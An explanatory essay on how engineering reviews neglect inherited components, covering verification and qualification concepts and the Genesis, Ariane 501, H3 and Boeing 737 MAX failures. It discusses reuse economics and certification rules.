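# Why engineering scrutiny concentrates on novel components and neglects inherited ones

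## What is an inherited component, and what is engineering review for?

Engineers rarely design a complicated system from nothing. A new spacecraft may carry a radio from one earlier mission, software from another, and requirements copied from a third. An inherited component is anything a project takes over from an earlier one, whether a part, a program, a dataset, a requirement, or an unwritten assumption. The space industry calls these components "heritage", or "legacy" when they are software.

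Before a system goes into use, engineers review its designs and test results for mistakes. They have limited time and tend to spend it on what is new. An old part has had years to show its faults, which is a reason to give it less attention, but several well-documented failures began in old parts that reviewers had passed over, or where an old part met a new one. So it is worth asking whether inherited components get too little attention and, if so, why.

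In 2004 the sample capsule of NASA's Genesis mission crashed in Utah because its parachutes never opened. The designers had drawn the switches that sense deceleration the wrong way up, and no review caught the error. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* partly blamed a "prevalent view that heritage designs required less scrutiny" and were inherently more reliable than new ones.

### The vocabulary of review

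Suppose a household has for years used an extension reel, a long cable wound on a drum, to run a 60-watt lamp in the shed, always with most of the cable still on the drum. One winter somebody carries the reel indoors to power a new 2,000-watt fan heater. The heater is the new component and the reel is the inherited one.

Current heats a cable, and the heat cannot easily escape when the cable is wound on a drum. The instructions for a reel sold by the British retailer B&Q therefore give two limits: 5 amperes (1,200 watts) with the cable wound, and 13 amperes (3,120 watts) with it fully unwound. Limits like these define an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which somebody has shown a component to work. At the 240 volts these figures imply, the lamp draws a quarter of an ampere and the heater about 8.3, so the heater is well outside the envelope unless somebody unwinds the cable.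 The danger is well known. London Fire Brigade's *Cables, fuses and leads* warns that a coiled drum lead can overheat and cause a fire, and the Health and Safety Authority's *Danger Associated with Electrical Cable Reels* gives similar advice to Irish users.

Verification checks whether the makers built a thing to its specification. For the reel, that means measuring the cable, checking the fuse, and passing 13 amperes through the unwound cable to see that it stays cool enough. Validation checks whether the specification is right for this use, including whether a reel that must be unwound to carry more than 5 amperes is a sensible choice for people who never unwind it. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* makes the same distinction, describing verification as proof that the product meets each written requirement and validation as proof that it does its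 intended job in its intended environment. The reel could pass every verification test and still start a fire if someone overloaded it with the cable wound.

Engineers can verify a product by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, describes testing as the most resource-intensive of the four. It also counts "similarity" as a form of analysis, in which the engineer argues that an item resembles a heritage product that has already passed. This shortcut is legitimate, but it can be no better than the resemblance between the two products or the engineer's comparison of them.

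Qualification is the part of verification that shows a design works with margin at the extremes of its envelope. The reel's manufacturer, for example, might run a few samples at full current in a hot room. NASA's engineers qualify a design once, however many copies they build, and repeat the work only if the design changes. Each copy then gets a smaller set of acceptance tests, which look for bad workmanship. This rule can miss a problem with an inherited component, because the conditions around it can change while its design stays the same. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, another chapter of the handbook, covers this case in principle. It calls for requalification when the environment is more extreme, and it advises engineers not to rely on a reused product's "pedigree" in a different system.

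In a design review, people examine all this evidence together. In NASA's *Glossary*, a preliminary design review shows that the design meets the requirements at acceptable risk before detailed work begins, and a critical design review shows that it is mature enough to build. A peer review brings in experts with no vested interest in the work. These meetings are valuable because somebody asks whether the existing tests and arguments cover the use now planned, though the meetings themselves involve no testing. In the household, the reviewer might be a visiting neighbour who asks how much power the heater draws, how much cable is on the drum, and how anyone knows that the reel can handle the load. If the family reads the heater's whole manual but never looks at the reel, they have reviewed only the new component.

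Now suppose that a screw terminal in the reel's plug has been loose since it left the factory. This is a latent flaw, a defect that is present all along but causes no failure until conditions change or chance triggers one. The heat in a bad joint rises with the square of the current. If the joint has a resistance of a tenth of an ohm, the lamp's current produces about six thousandths of a watt there, too little to notice, while the heater's current produces about seven watts in the same tiny space. The loose screw would be a defect even with the cable fully unwound. The wound drum is a sound part in the wrong conditions, so a reviewer who looks only for defects will miss it, even if they find the screw.

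### Parts, programs and assumptions

The simplest kind of inheritance is physical. A project reuses an existing part, or builds new copies from existing drawings. Rosalind Lewis and Dana Speece of the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space systems, wrote a procedure for deciding when to do this, *Reuse of Hardware and Software Products* (2010). It defines heritage hardware as hardware that has already been through both qualification and use. NASA's glossary bases heritage on the service record: time in service, number of units, time between failures, and cycles of use. Both definitions concern a component's past, so it can satisfy either one without anyone having considered its next use. A component can also have a high technology readiness level, a score for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, without anyone having done so.

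A component from a familiar vendor can also differ from those supplied before. In one of the industry cases that Lewis and Speece collected, four programmes bought transmitters from a vendor with a long record of reliability. When engineers opened one to trace a small change in performance, they also found capacitors coated in pure tin. A supplier three tiers down had substituted them for parts with a tin-lead coating and delivered more than 3,000. All four programmes had to take their hardware apart and rework it.

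Software is the second thing that projects inherit. It does not wear out, and every copy is identical to the original. If the household's reel has a programmable plug, set years ago to switch on at dusk, the program is as correct as it was on its first day, but it will now turn on a heater in an empty room. "Software" also covers more than code. ECSS (2011), a handbook from the European body that sets space engineering standards, lists requirements, modules, libraries, documents, plans, tests and data among the things a project can reuse. Reused tests deserve some suspicion because whoever wrote them was checking for what mattered to the earlier system.

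Requirements and unwritten assumptions are the hardest inherited components to see. In the household, the assumption is that the reel can stay wound. No one decided this; it was true with a lamp on the end, and it became a habit. For Genesis, engineers reused a key requirement from an earlier mission, Stardust, for releasing the first parachute. It specified "descending X axial deceleration" with no diagram or coordinate system to show which direction that was. They expected readers to understand the phrase because people on Stardust had. Lewis and Speece describe another programme, in which engineers tried out a design change on an engineering model, a ground copy of the spacecraft. The change improved performance on the model but worsened it on the flight hardware. The original designer had known that the two differed and had judged the difference insignificant more than ten years before.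 The engineer who inherited the model did not know about it.

Verifiers check a product against its requirements, so when an inherited requirement no longer fits, they will approve a product that does the wrong thing even if they make no mistakes. Only validation, or a reviewer who questions the requirement, can catch that.

### Why reuse is normally sensible

Reuse is still sensible. A family that bought a new reel for every appliance would spend more and would swap a cable with a known history for one with none. Engineers reuse things for much the same reasons. NASA's software engineering handbook gives the standard argument that reusing existing components can produce a system sooner and at lower cost, if someone planned for reuse when first writing them.

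Reusing a component does bring savings, though not always where managers expect them. According to NASA's chapter on product realization, the savings come mainly from skipping full requalification, detailed internal specifications and some of the paperwork, which a project can do when everything is the same, including the environment and the way the item is operated. The project can also reasonably expect the item to pass its acceptance tests without rework, but the chapter does not say that it can cut the tests themselves.

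Reused items also tend to contain fewer faults, because earlier users have already run into many of them. The evidence for this is decent in software. Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007), in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, searched journals and major conferences from 1994 to 2005 for industry studies and found eleven papers. In five studies, systematic reuse was associated with significantly lower defect density. All eleven papers were observational, so part of the difference may come from the kind of organisation that reuses code systematically, or from the kind of code that people choose to reuse. The count also includes only defects that somebody finds, so if people look less hard at reused code, some of its good record could be due to missed defects. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, since users run into faults whether or not reviewers do.

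However, Lewis and Speece report that the assumptions behind reuse have "increasingly" proved invalid. One of their programmes based its computing and data system on a previous mission and budgeted a fraction of the earlier engineering hours, but used more hours than its predecessor. Another planned to drop in existing circuit boards, but the inherited drawings were so full of handwritten corrections that it could not use them. These cases show how reuse goes wrong but not how often, because Lewis and Speece picked them as examples of reuse without a thorough enough assessment.

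The Genesis investigators took a position between the two, accepting that heritage items may carry lower cost, schedule and technical risk, but only where the project fully understands the design and has kept its configuration under control. They thought this happens less often than people assume, because few heritage designs meet every requirement of a new application and the original designer has usually moved on.

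### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who complain that engineers neglect old parts are usually making several claims at once. The mildest, the attention claim, is that inherited components get less review than new ones. The neglect claim is that they get less review than their risk warrants. The causal claim is that particular features of organisations and human judgement cause the neglect, such as confidence from past success or a division of work that leaves nobody responsible for the old part.

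The attention claim is the easiest to test in principle, because one could count review hours, test runs or questions asked, and compare old parts with new. Genesis provides direct evidence from one project. Reviewers there paid less attention to the details of the circuit that fired the parachutes, and the outside "Red Team" groups assigned to the electronics unit examined neither its design nor the method of verifying it, because they thought a heritage design was unlikely to have a problem. The investigators added that heritage items generally get less scrutiny throughout NASA. They were experienced and are probably right, but they based this on judgement rather than measurement.

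Even if the attention claim is true everywhere, the neglect claim does not follow, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose failure would be equally serious in two parts, and an hour of review has a one-in-five chance of finding any flaw present. The new part has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw and the inherited part 1 per cent. The value of another hour on a part is proportional to the chance that it still has an undiscovered flaw, and each hour of review reduces that chance by a fifth. A reviewer with ten hours should spend them all on the new part, because even the tenth hour there is worth more than the first hour on the inherited one. If a change of use raises the inherited part's chance of a flaw to 5 per cent, the best split becomes seven hours on the new part and three on the inherited one. The inherited part should get less review in both cases, but giving it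 none is correct only in the first. An observer could not tell from a record of the hours spent which case applied.

Establishing neglect therefore requires estimating the risk as well as counting the hours of review. The Genesis investigators judged it likely that the standards applied to new hardware would have prevented or exposed the error. Their judgment is persuasive about the Genesis electronics unit, but it is weaker evidence about inherited components in general, partly because nobody convenes a board of inquiry when a lightly reviewed old part works. The belief that the unit was a heritage design was also wrong. According to NASA slides on the accident, the project had found during development that it needed more functions than the heritage equipment offered. The label "heritage" lowered scrutiny of a substantially new unit, which is a serious failing but a different one from neglecting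 a part that really was old.

The causal claim needs still more evidence, because a component can miss proper review for reasons unrelated to its age. The Genesis inquiry listed unfounded confidence in heritage as one of six categories of cause. The Red Team had three days to review documents and meet the project's engineers. The critical design review for the electronics unit took four hours and consisted of 148 pages of charts with little technical content. A review like that could have missed flaws in a new unit too. The causes are also hard to separate, because the investigators found that a fixed budget, enforced by the threat of cancellation, had pushed the project towards heritage hardware.

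## How did inherited equipment figure in the first-flight failures of Ariane 5 and H3?

In the Genesis accident, reviewers trusted a unit as heritage when much of it was new. Ariane 5 and H3 are closer to the case people usually have in mind. Europe's Ariane 5 carried old equipment from its predecessor, Ariane 4, Japan's H3 carried old equipment from its predecessor, H-IIA, and each rocket failed on its first flight. Investigators proved what destroyed the first Ariane 5 but never proved a single cause for H3's first failure, so H3 is weaker evidence. H3 failed again in 2025, most likely because of a new part.

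### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 swerved off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and CNES, the French space agency, appointed a board of inquiry. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that searchers recovered both guidance units. Investigators read the units' memories and reproduced the failure in simulation, so the technical cause is not in serious doubt.

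The Ariane 5 failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and the direction it is pointing and sends these measurements to the main computer. The computer steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

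Part of that software aligned the guidance unit before launch by determining which way was down and which way was north while the rocket stood still on the pad. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but Ariane 4's engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which it did nine seconds before the end of the countdown. This let controllers restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989.

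Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. Its engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", and the board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That is a reasonable concern, since changing working software often breaks it. As a result, a function with no purpose in flight kept running for about the first 40 seconds after lift-off.

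The function calculated the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program then converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds into the flight the number exceeded the limit.

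The rest took little more than two seconds:

1. The conversion failed in the standby unit, which shut itself down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
2. As it failed, the active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer used this as if it were flight data.
3. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.
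4. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The overflow alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software error, and the board traced this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit makes sense when one of its chips breaks, because the other unit can take over. But two units running the same program on the same inputs will fail in the same way, so the rule shut down both even though their hardware was working.

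### Why nobody caught the overflow

The developers had analysed every operation, including these conversions, that could cause an error of this kind, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to meet a target of keeping the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They chose these three because they believed each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

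This was wrong for the horizontal bias, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The source code also contained no justification for the choice. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it, but there was so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

The inherited software had once received detailed attention, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory. It did what it had always done, but in conditions outside its operating envelope. The board called the fault in the number conversion a design error, which is fair, because the designers had never fully worked out what values the number could take after lift-off. Even so, a reviewer who looked for coding mistakes and considered only Ariane 4 would have had some reason to pass the software.

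The project had two good opportunities to catch the overflow in testing, even if every reviewer missed it. The first was the testing of the guidance unit by itself, which was rigorous and covered environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody ran the unit through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, mainly because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's requirements and specification. The supplier could therefore meet the specification without showing that the unit would work on Ariane 5. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals, and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation, would have exposed the failure.

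The second opportunity was the simulation of complete flights. In these "closed-loop" tests, the main computer steers a simulated rocket, and the rocket's simulated movements feed back into the computer. The engineers first planned to include the real guidance units, with artificial signals in place of the sensors. In 1992 they changed their minds and used software models of the units instead, for four reasons:

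- They considered the units fully qualified by the earlier equipment tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- They could simulate failures only with a model, and not with real equipment.
- The units worked in cycles of one millisecond and the test facility in cycles of six, which would complicate the electronics and might reduce precision further.

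The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed the purpose of the test, which was to show that the whole system worked in this particular rocket. It saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, had already validated such a critical unit. It would have given up some precision to test with the real units.

The 1992 decision is weak evidence of misplaced trust in an old part. Three of the four reasons for it concern the test equipment, and the fourth could apply just as well to a new unit that had passed its equipment tests. The decision to keep the alignment function is better evidence that a good record discouraged people from looking again, though even there the board inferred the motive.

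The project was not careless in general. All the major partners and some outside experts took part in its reviews. The board noted that reviewers in a programme of this size deal with thousands of potential failures, and it accepted that software errors of this type are hard to find. But the reviewers did not fully analyse the software's limitations, notice that the tests could not expose them, or realise what running the alignment function in flight might cause. The board therefore counted the review process as a contributory factor.

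The Ariane 5 failure is good evidence of neglect of inherited equipment in one case, because the trajectory was known to have changed and nobody made the check that this warranted. It is weaker evidence that scrutiny concentrates on new components, because the board did not report how much time reviewers spent on the guidance unit or on newer equipment. The old unit may have had less review than the new parts, or only the wrong kind.

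### H3's first flight

H3 first flew on 7 March 2023, carrying an Earth observation satellite. The first stage worked and separated, but the second-stage engine did not ignite, and controllers destroyed the rocket about 14 minutes after launch. The fullest account is the final report that JAXA, Japan's space agency, submitted to the science ministry, *H3 ロケット試験機 1 号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る報告書* (2023).

H3's second-stage engine was an improved version of H-IIA's and carried essentially the same electrical equipment, including the exciter, which produces the spark that lights the engine. H3's designers had replaced much of the electrical system upstream of the engine. A new power controller fed the engine through two parallel channels, A and B, and each channel would cut the power if it detected too much current or voltage. H-IIA's power distribution box had no such detection.

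Flight data show that the engine received the command to ignite. About six milliseconds after power reached the exciter, the current was still normal, but by about ten milliseconds it was too high. Channel A cut the power, then channel B took over and did the same, leaving the engine without electricity to work its valves and make a spark. A complete short circuit that was already there would have drawn a large current at once, so something must have failed in those few milliseconds.

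JAXA's investigators had difficulty establishing more than this because the rocket had sent the relevant voltage readings only eight times a second and the debris fell into the Pacific. They drew up 20 detailed failure scenarios, 18 involving equipment that H3 shared with H-IIA and two specific to H3. After months of tests they could not rule out seven, which they sorted into three groups.

The five scenarios in the first group all involve a short circuit inside the exciter. The exciter's parts sit very close together, so one that was slightly out of place could touch another part or the metal case. Vibration and shock during launch could then wear through the insulation or close any remaining gap. When the power came on, heat at the contact point could turn a slight short into a complete one, which would explain the delay.

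The exciter was an old part, but engineers had recently found and addressed similar faults in it. In 2019 they twice found exciters for H-IIA in which badly stowed coils had caused a short to the case, and in 2020 they found one with a badly bonded semiconductor chip. They changed how they stowed the coils and replaced the exciter on the first H3 with one that had a sound chip. In one of the five versions, the short starts with metal dust from a repair in which a transistor was replaced.

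In the second scenario, one of the exciter's transistors broke down because the voltage across it was too high. JAXA's investigators found in a simulation that the voltage might exceed the transistor's maximum rating, then confirmed by measuring a working exciter that it did. Exciters of the same design had flown 182 times on H-IIA and its larger variant, H-IIB, apparently without trouble. Such a record can show that the transistor seldom fails without showing that it has the margin its designers intended.

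The tests of this scenario were inconclusive. The investigators ran a new exciter past its rated life and repeatedly applied excessive voltage to the transistor in working circuits, but nothing broke. They got a short only when they connected transistors directly to a power supply and raised the voltage above the rating, and some transistors were weaker than others. The flight exciter might have contained an unusually weak one, but nobody can check that now.

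The third scenario begins when a component in channel A of the new power controller fails. The voltage rises and destroys a diode that the designers had added to protect the equipment downstream. The resulting surge passes along the electrical return path and upsets channel B, which fails in the same way. The investigators reproduced only part of this sequence. When they deliberately destroyed the diode in channel A of a real controller, channel B was disturbed, but its diode survived.

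JAXA concluded that one of these three scenarios caused the failure, though no one has proved which, and it corrected the equipment for all three. Two of them begin in the inherited exciter, but nobody has shown that the three are equally likely, so the count does not give the probability that the failure began there.

### What JAXA thought lay behind each scenario

In *H3ロケット試験機1号機打上げ失敗原因調査状況* (2023), the JAXA managers Sato (佐藤) and Okada (岡田) give the most detailed account of why these weaknesses were missed. For each scenario, they asked repeatedly why it could have happened.

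On the short circuits, investigators found that engineers had relied on the exciter's record since H-II, the rocket before H-IIA. The engineers also believed that the gaps between its parts could not change after assembly, because resin held much of the interior in place. They knew about the earlier insulation faults but thought they had dealt with them adequately, and that redesigning the exciter would be riskier than leaving it alone.

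The transistor has a similar history. Designers had settled the exciter's basic design before H-II, and when engineers adopted it for H3, nobody checked whether the original assessment of its parts had been adequate. The factory still used measuring instruments from the original development, and their resolution was too low to reveal the excess voltage. According to Sato and Okada, engineers saw no need for better instruments and preferred to avoid the faults that new equipment might introduce. The Ariane board suspected much the same reasoning behind the alignment function.

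The new controller had a different problem. Its designers had not fully assessed whether the protective diode could survive the voltages that a fault might produce. They also had not tested every such fault, partly because the large currents could destroy the equipment and endanger people.

Most of these explanations concern failures that may never have happened. The transistor, however, did run above its rating, and people had built, tested and flown exciters of this design for decades without noticing. That was a lapse in the review of an inherited component, whether or not it caused the loss of JAXA's rocket.

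The H3 lapse was also different in kind from the one on Ariane 5. The exciter's transistor was overstressed on H-IIA too, so the problem did not depend on H3 pushing the exciter outside its old envelope. This was a latent flaw, as defined in the previous section, and a reviewer could have found it without knowing anything about H3. JAXA evidently took this view, because it also corrected the exciters on the next H-IIA.

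The new rocket changed the exciter's surroundings in at least one respect, because the shock when the two stages separated was stronger than the specified level. During development, JAXA had not tested the separation with a full-scale second stage and real explosive charges. It carried out such tests after the accident and found that the equipment under suspicion could withstand the shock. JAXA therefore ruled out the stronger shock as the cause, though an ordinary jolt could still have moved a part that was already out of place.

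### A new joint on H3 No. 8

The failure of H3 No. 8 on 22 December 2025 is evidence against concluding from these two cases that old parts deserve most of the worry. The rocket was carrying a navigation satellite on a cone-shaped adapter attached to the second stage. JAXA's *H3 ロケット 8 号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る報告書* (2026) describes the adapter as a new development for H3. It consists of four panels, each with an aluminium honeycomb between skins of carbon-fibre plastic. Bolts held the panels together on H-IIA, but the engineers used adhesive on H3 to reduce weight and cost, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's article *Failure cause of H3 rocket No. 8 identified* (2026).

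During manufacture, heating made some areas around the joints hotter than the specification allowed. The heat weakened the adhesive there and expanded the air inside the honeycomb, and the skin began to peel away from the core. The peeling spread when the rocket reached space, because there was no longer any outside pressure to counter the air inside. The shock of the nose cover separating then broke the adapter.

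The satellite dropped towards the second stage's hydrogen tank and damaged the pipe that kept the tank under pressure. Thrust from the first stage held the satellite there until the first-stage engines stopped, and then it drifted away. The second-stage engine then fired with 20 to 35 per cent less thrust than it should have. JAXA worked out that the stage still reached the planned intermediate orbit, after burning for only about 5 per cent longer than usual, because it no longer had a satellite to carry. The second burn failed soon after it began.

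The evidence is much better for the H3 No. 8 failure than for the first flight. JAXA found similar peeling in adapters it had already built, and reproduced the mechanism on the ground. In June 2026 it flew a repaired adapter with extra sensors on H3 No. 6, and the measurements agreed with its calculations. That adapter bore only about a third of the standard design load, so the flight was not a severe test. *H3 ロケット８号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る調査・安全小委員会 報告書* (2026), the final report from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), calls the peeling "extremely likely" to have been the main cause.

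This joint was new, and engineers had paid attention to it. They had identified risks in the new technology but expected tests of another configuration, which they thought more demanding, to cover them. They also knew that the panels might overheat during bonding and that they needed to control the temperature. They later split the joint's connecting piece in two, but nobody realised that this might make part of the joint too hot.

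The adapter behaved as predicted in its qualification test, so the engineers did not inspect its interior afterwards. They had also not planned to test it to destruction, because they needed the specimen for another test. According to JST, the project manager, Makoto Arita, told the ministry's subcommittee that the team's slogan was "Test as you fly", but that shock tests in a vacuum are difficult.

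MEXT also observed that if engineers do not make the risks of a new technology explicit at the start, and manufacture and testing then go smoothly, later reviews are less likely to find them. A new part can evidently gain some of the trust given to inherited parts within a single programme, before it is reused in another. By December 2025, H3 had flown successfully five times in a row.

### Comparing the cases

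The table separates the two inherited-exciter scenarios from the new-controller scenario on H3's first flight, since they would have needed different checks.

| Case | What had changed | Who could have noticed | Which check would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The trajectory; the guidance software stayed almost the same | The partners who left the new trajectory out of the specification, and the reviewers | Running the real guidance unit on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory |
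| H3 flight 1, exciter | The power system and the launch environment; the basic exciter design stayed the same | Engineers who dealt with the faults of 2019 and 2020, or who adopted the exciter for H3 | X-ray scans for misplaced parts, and precise measurement of the transistor's voltage |
| H3 flight 1, controller | The controller itself, which was new | The designers of its protective circuit | A simulated power fault, at some risk to the equipment |
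| H3 No. 8 | Adhesive replaced bolts, and engineers later altered the joint | Engineers who assessed the alteration | Inspection of the adapter's interior after qualification |

Some of the checks in the last column are more certain to have worked than others. After the Ariane accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. Better measurements on H3's exciter would have revealed a transistor operating above its rating. That is a good reason to correct the design, but the engine might still not have ignited. Inspecting the adapter would have helped only if the test specimen had peeled as the later ones did.

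In the Ariane case, the transistor scenario and the failure of H3 No. 8, engineers relied on evidence that did not answer the question they faced. Ariane's engineers relied on equipment tests that did not include the new trajectory, H3's relied on an assessment of the exciter from before H-II, and the adapter's relied on tests of another configuration. The mistake is therefore not limited to inherited components. It may be harder to notice with them, because the original tests are years old and the people who know the tests' limits have often left, whereas the adapter's engineers could have asked a colleague.

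Three failed flights cannot show whether old or new parts are more dangerous. H3 had flown ten times by November 2026, with two failures, according to Jspace News' *Japan's H3 rocket after ten flights, explained* (2026). At most one of those failures began in an inherited component, and JAXA went back to using bolts after the other.

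## How do organisations decide what gets reviewed?

Ariane 5's reviewers faced thousands of possible failures and could not study each one closely. Every large project has this problem, so before a review begins, people have already made many of the choices about what to examine. Managers set a budget, and company procedures and government regulations then direct much of it towards whatever is new. US defence programmes, for instance, concentrate their assessments of technical maturity on the parts they label "critical technology elements". This is mostly deliberate and often sensible, but it depends on somebody correctly judging what is new.

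### Savings promised in the proposal

NASA chooses missions for its Discovery and New Frontiers planetary programmes by competition. Teams propose missions within a fixed cost limit, and typically cite inherited hardware and software as a reason to expect lower costs or less risk. A team that planned to examine an inherited unit as thoroughly as a new one would have to include that work in its bid, and might lose to a team that planned a lighter review.

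Once a team's proposal has won, the saving expected from the inherited design is part of its budget. Lewis and Speece report that people then see further qualification testing of that design as "scope creep", or unplanned growth in the work, and usually do not evaluate its effects adequately. The same test would have been an ordinary expense if the team had included it in the proposal. Alternatives to the inherited design also become less attractive as the project goes on, so a late test may reveal a problem when switching designs is no longer practical.

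NASA's office for the two programmes studied five missions that had exceeded their planned costs (Barley, Bacskay and Newhouse, *Heritage and Advanced Technology Systems Engineering Lessons Learned*, 2010). Costs had grown by 31 per cent on average, compared with about 2 per cent on earlier missions. On four of the five, optimistic assumptions about inherited components or the readiness of technology had raised costs and delayed the work.

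One team reused a scientific instrument to take the same measurements around a different planet. The stronger radiation there required a redesign, which used up all of the instrument's reserve time and almost all of its reserve money. Another team claimed heritage for electronics that a different project was still developing, so it planned less systems engineering. It then had to make significant design changes late in development, and the launch slipped by a year.

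These are failures of estimation more than of review. Most of the projects did review their inherited components in detail, and Barley and colleagues found that the reviews caught technical problems before they could harm the missions, but too late to fix them cheaply. This weakens the neglect claim, at least in its strongest form, since a project can badly underestimate the work an old part needs and still find the part's flaws.

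However, Barley and colleagues also noticed that inherited components grew less like the originals as engineers modified them, typically without the rigorous review a new design would have received. They describe one flaw that was missed, in an inherited sensor circuit. They do not name the mission, but the description fits Genesis, which belonged to the Discovery programme, so this is probably not a second example.

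The office picked these five missions because they had overrun, so the study cannot show how often reuse raises costs. New technology also caused trouble. One team had to qualify new thermal, communications, materials and fuel-tank designs at once, and had underestimated how much these would complicate the rest of the work.

### Changes labelled minor

Engineers keep changing a design after the customer approves it, and the customer cannot review every change. American defence contractors therefore sort changes into two classes. A Class I change affects something the customer cares about, such as how a part fits or what it does, and needs the customer's approval. A Class II change is minor, and the contractor can normally make it without asking. Someone has to choose the class before any review, and if they mistake a Class I change for a Class II change, the customer may not get the chance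 to catch the error.

According to Lewis and Speece, a subcontractor removed a piece of insulating foam before IFT-10, a US missile-defence test in December 2002, to make the system easier to monitor. The subcontractor labelled the change Class II, and neither the prime contractor nor the customer reviewed it. In the test, a booster rocket was supposed to release a "kill vehicle", which would then steer itself into a target in space. Without the foam, a pin vibrated too much and broke. The pin should have activated a laser that released the restraints between the kill vehicle and the booster, so the two stayed attached and the test failed.

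Lewis and Speece give only a short account and do not explain why the subcontractor thought the change was minor. It may have seemed minor because taking out foam to improve monitoring does not sound like a change to the release mechanism. The prime contractor might not have spotted the danger either. But the case shows why it is risky to let the person making a change decide alone how much it matters. The subcontractor knew about the foam, but the people who could best judge the effect on the rest of the vehicle may have worked elsewhere.

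### Old certificates for new aircraft

Aviation regulators sort designs in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when it approves an aircraft design. If the design has a "novel or unusual" feature that current standards do not adequately cover, the agency writes special conditions for it. A manufacturer that develops a new version of an approved aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one.

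The Changed Product Rule requires a change and the areas it affects to meet the latest standards by default. The manufacturer can use older standards if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the latest ones would be impractical or add little to safety. Nobody has to reassess areas that the change does not affect.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a derivative of this kind. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. It certified the MAX in 2017, under a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied. Two MAXs then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

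The team concentrated on a new software function called MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle of attack was high. A vane on each side of the nose measures this angle, at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of these sensors at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down, stop when the pilot corrected it, and start again. The FAA's *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

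Boeing had not changed the sensors from the previous 737, and MCAS took readings from them without affecting them. The rule required engineers to examine the change and the areas affected by the change, so it did not cover an unchanged sensor that fed a new function. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change", which would have covered such a sensor.

This gap mattered because a faulty sensor on the earlier 737 could confuse the crew with false warnings, but on the MAX it could also set off MCAS. The team found that Boeing had carried over its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a false angle of attack without formally checking whether they still held. Boeing had also reused parts of the earlier aircraft's safety assessment without evaluating them sufficiently.

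### When new software counts as old

MCAS was new to the 737, but Boeing's engineers did not regard it as "new or novel", partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker derived from the 767. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, since the two versions differed in important ways. The tanker's software had settings only for high speeds, as did Boeing's first version for the MAX. Engineers then added settings for low speeds because flight tests showed that the MAX handled unacceptably as it approached a stall.

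The team found no sign that Boeing had repeated its safety analysis after this. Boeing had decided that the low-speed settings needed no new assessment because high speed was the critical case. It had also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would return the aircraft to balanced flight after each. The team wrote that the crews on the accident flights had not behaved as Boeing assumed.

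Some of Boeing's assumptions came from the regulator. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and Boeing used the four-second total as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should have been able to correct. The three-second figure was inherited from a time, decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and it had become part of the standard for checking the aircraft. The team could find no study that supported the guidance, and it cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the problem.

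The FAA was badly placed to notice any of this. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The Boeing organisation to which the FAA delegated certification work had about 1,500 people. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. Many of Boeing's submissions were revisions of documents for the earlier 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them.

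The team believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have exposed the danger. Hindsight makes such judgements easier, but the team had also spent two weeks going through Boeing's certification records. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, the interactions between systems, or the crew.

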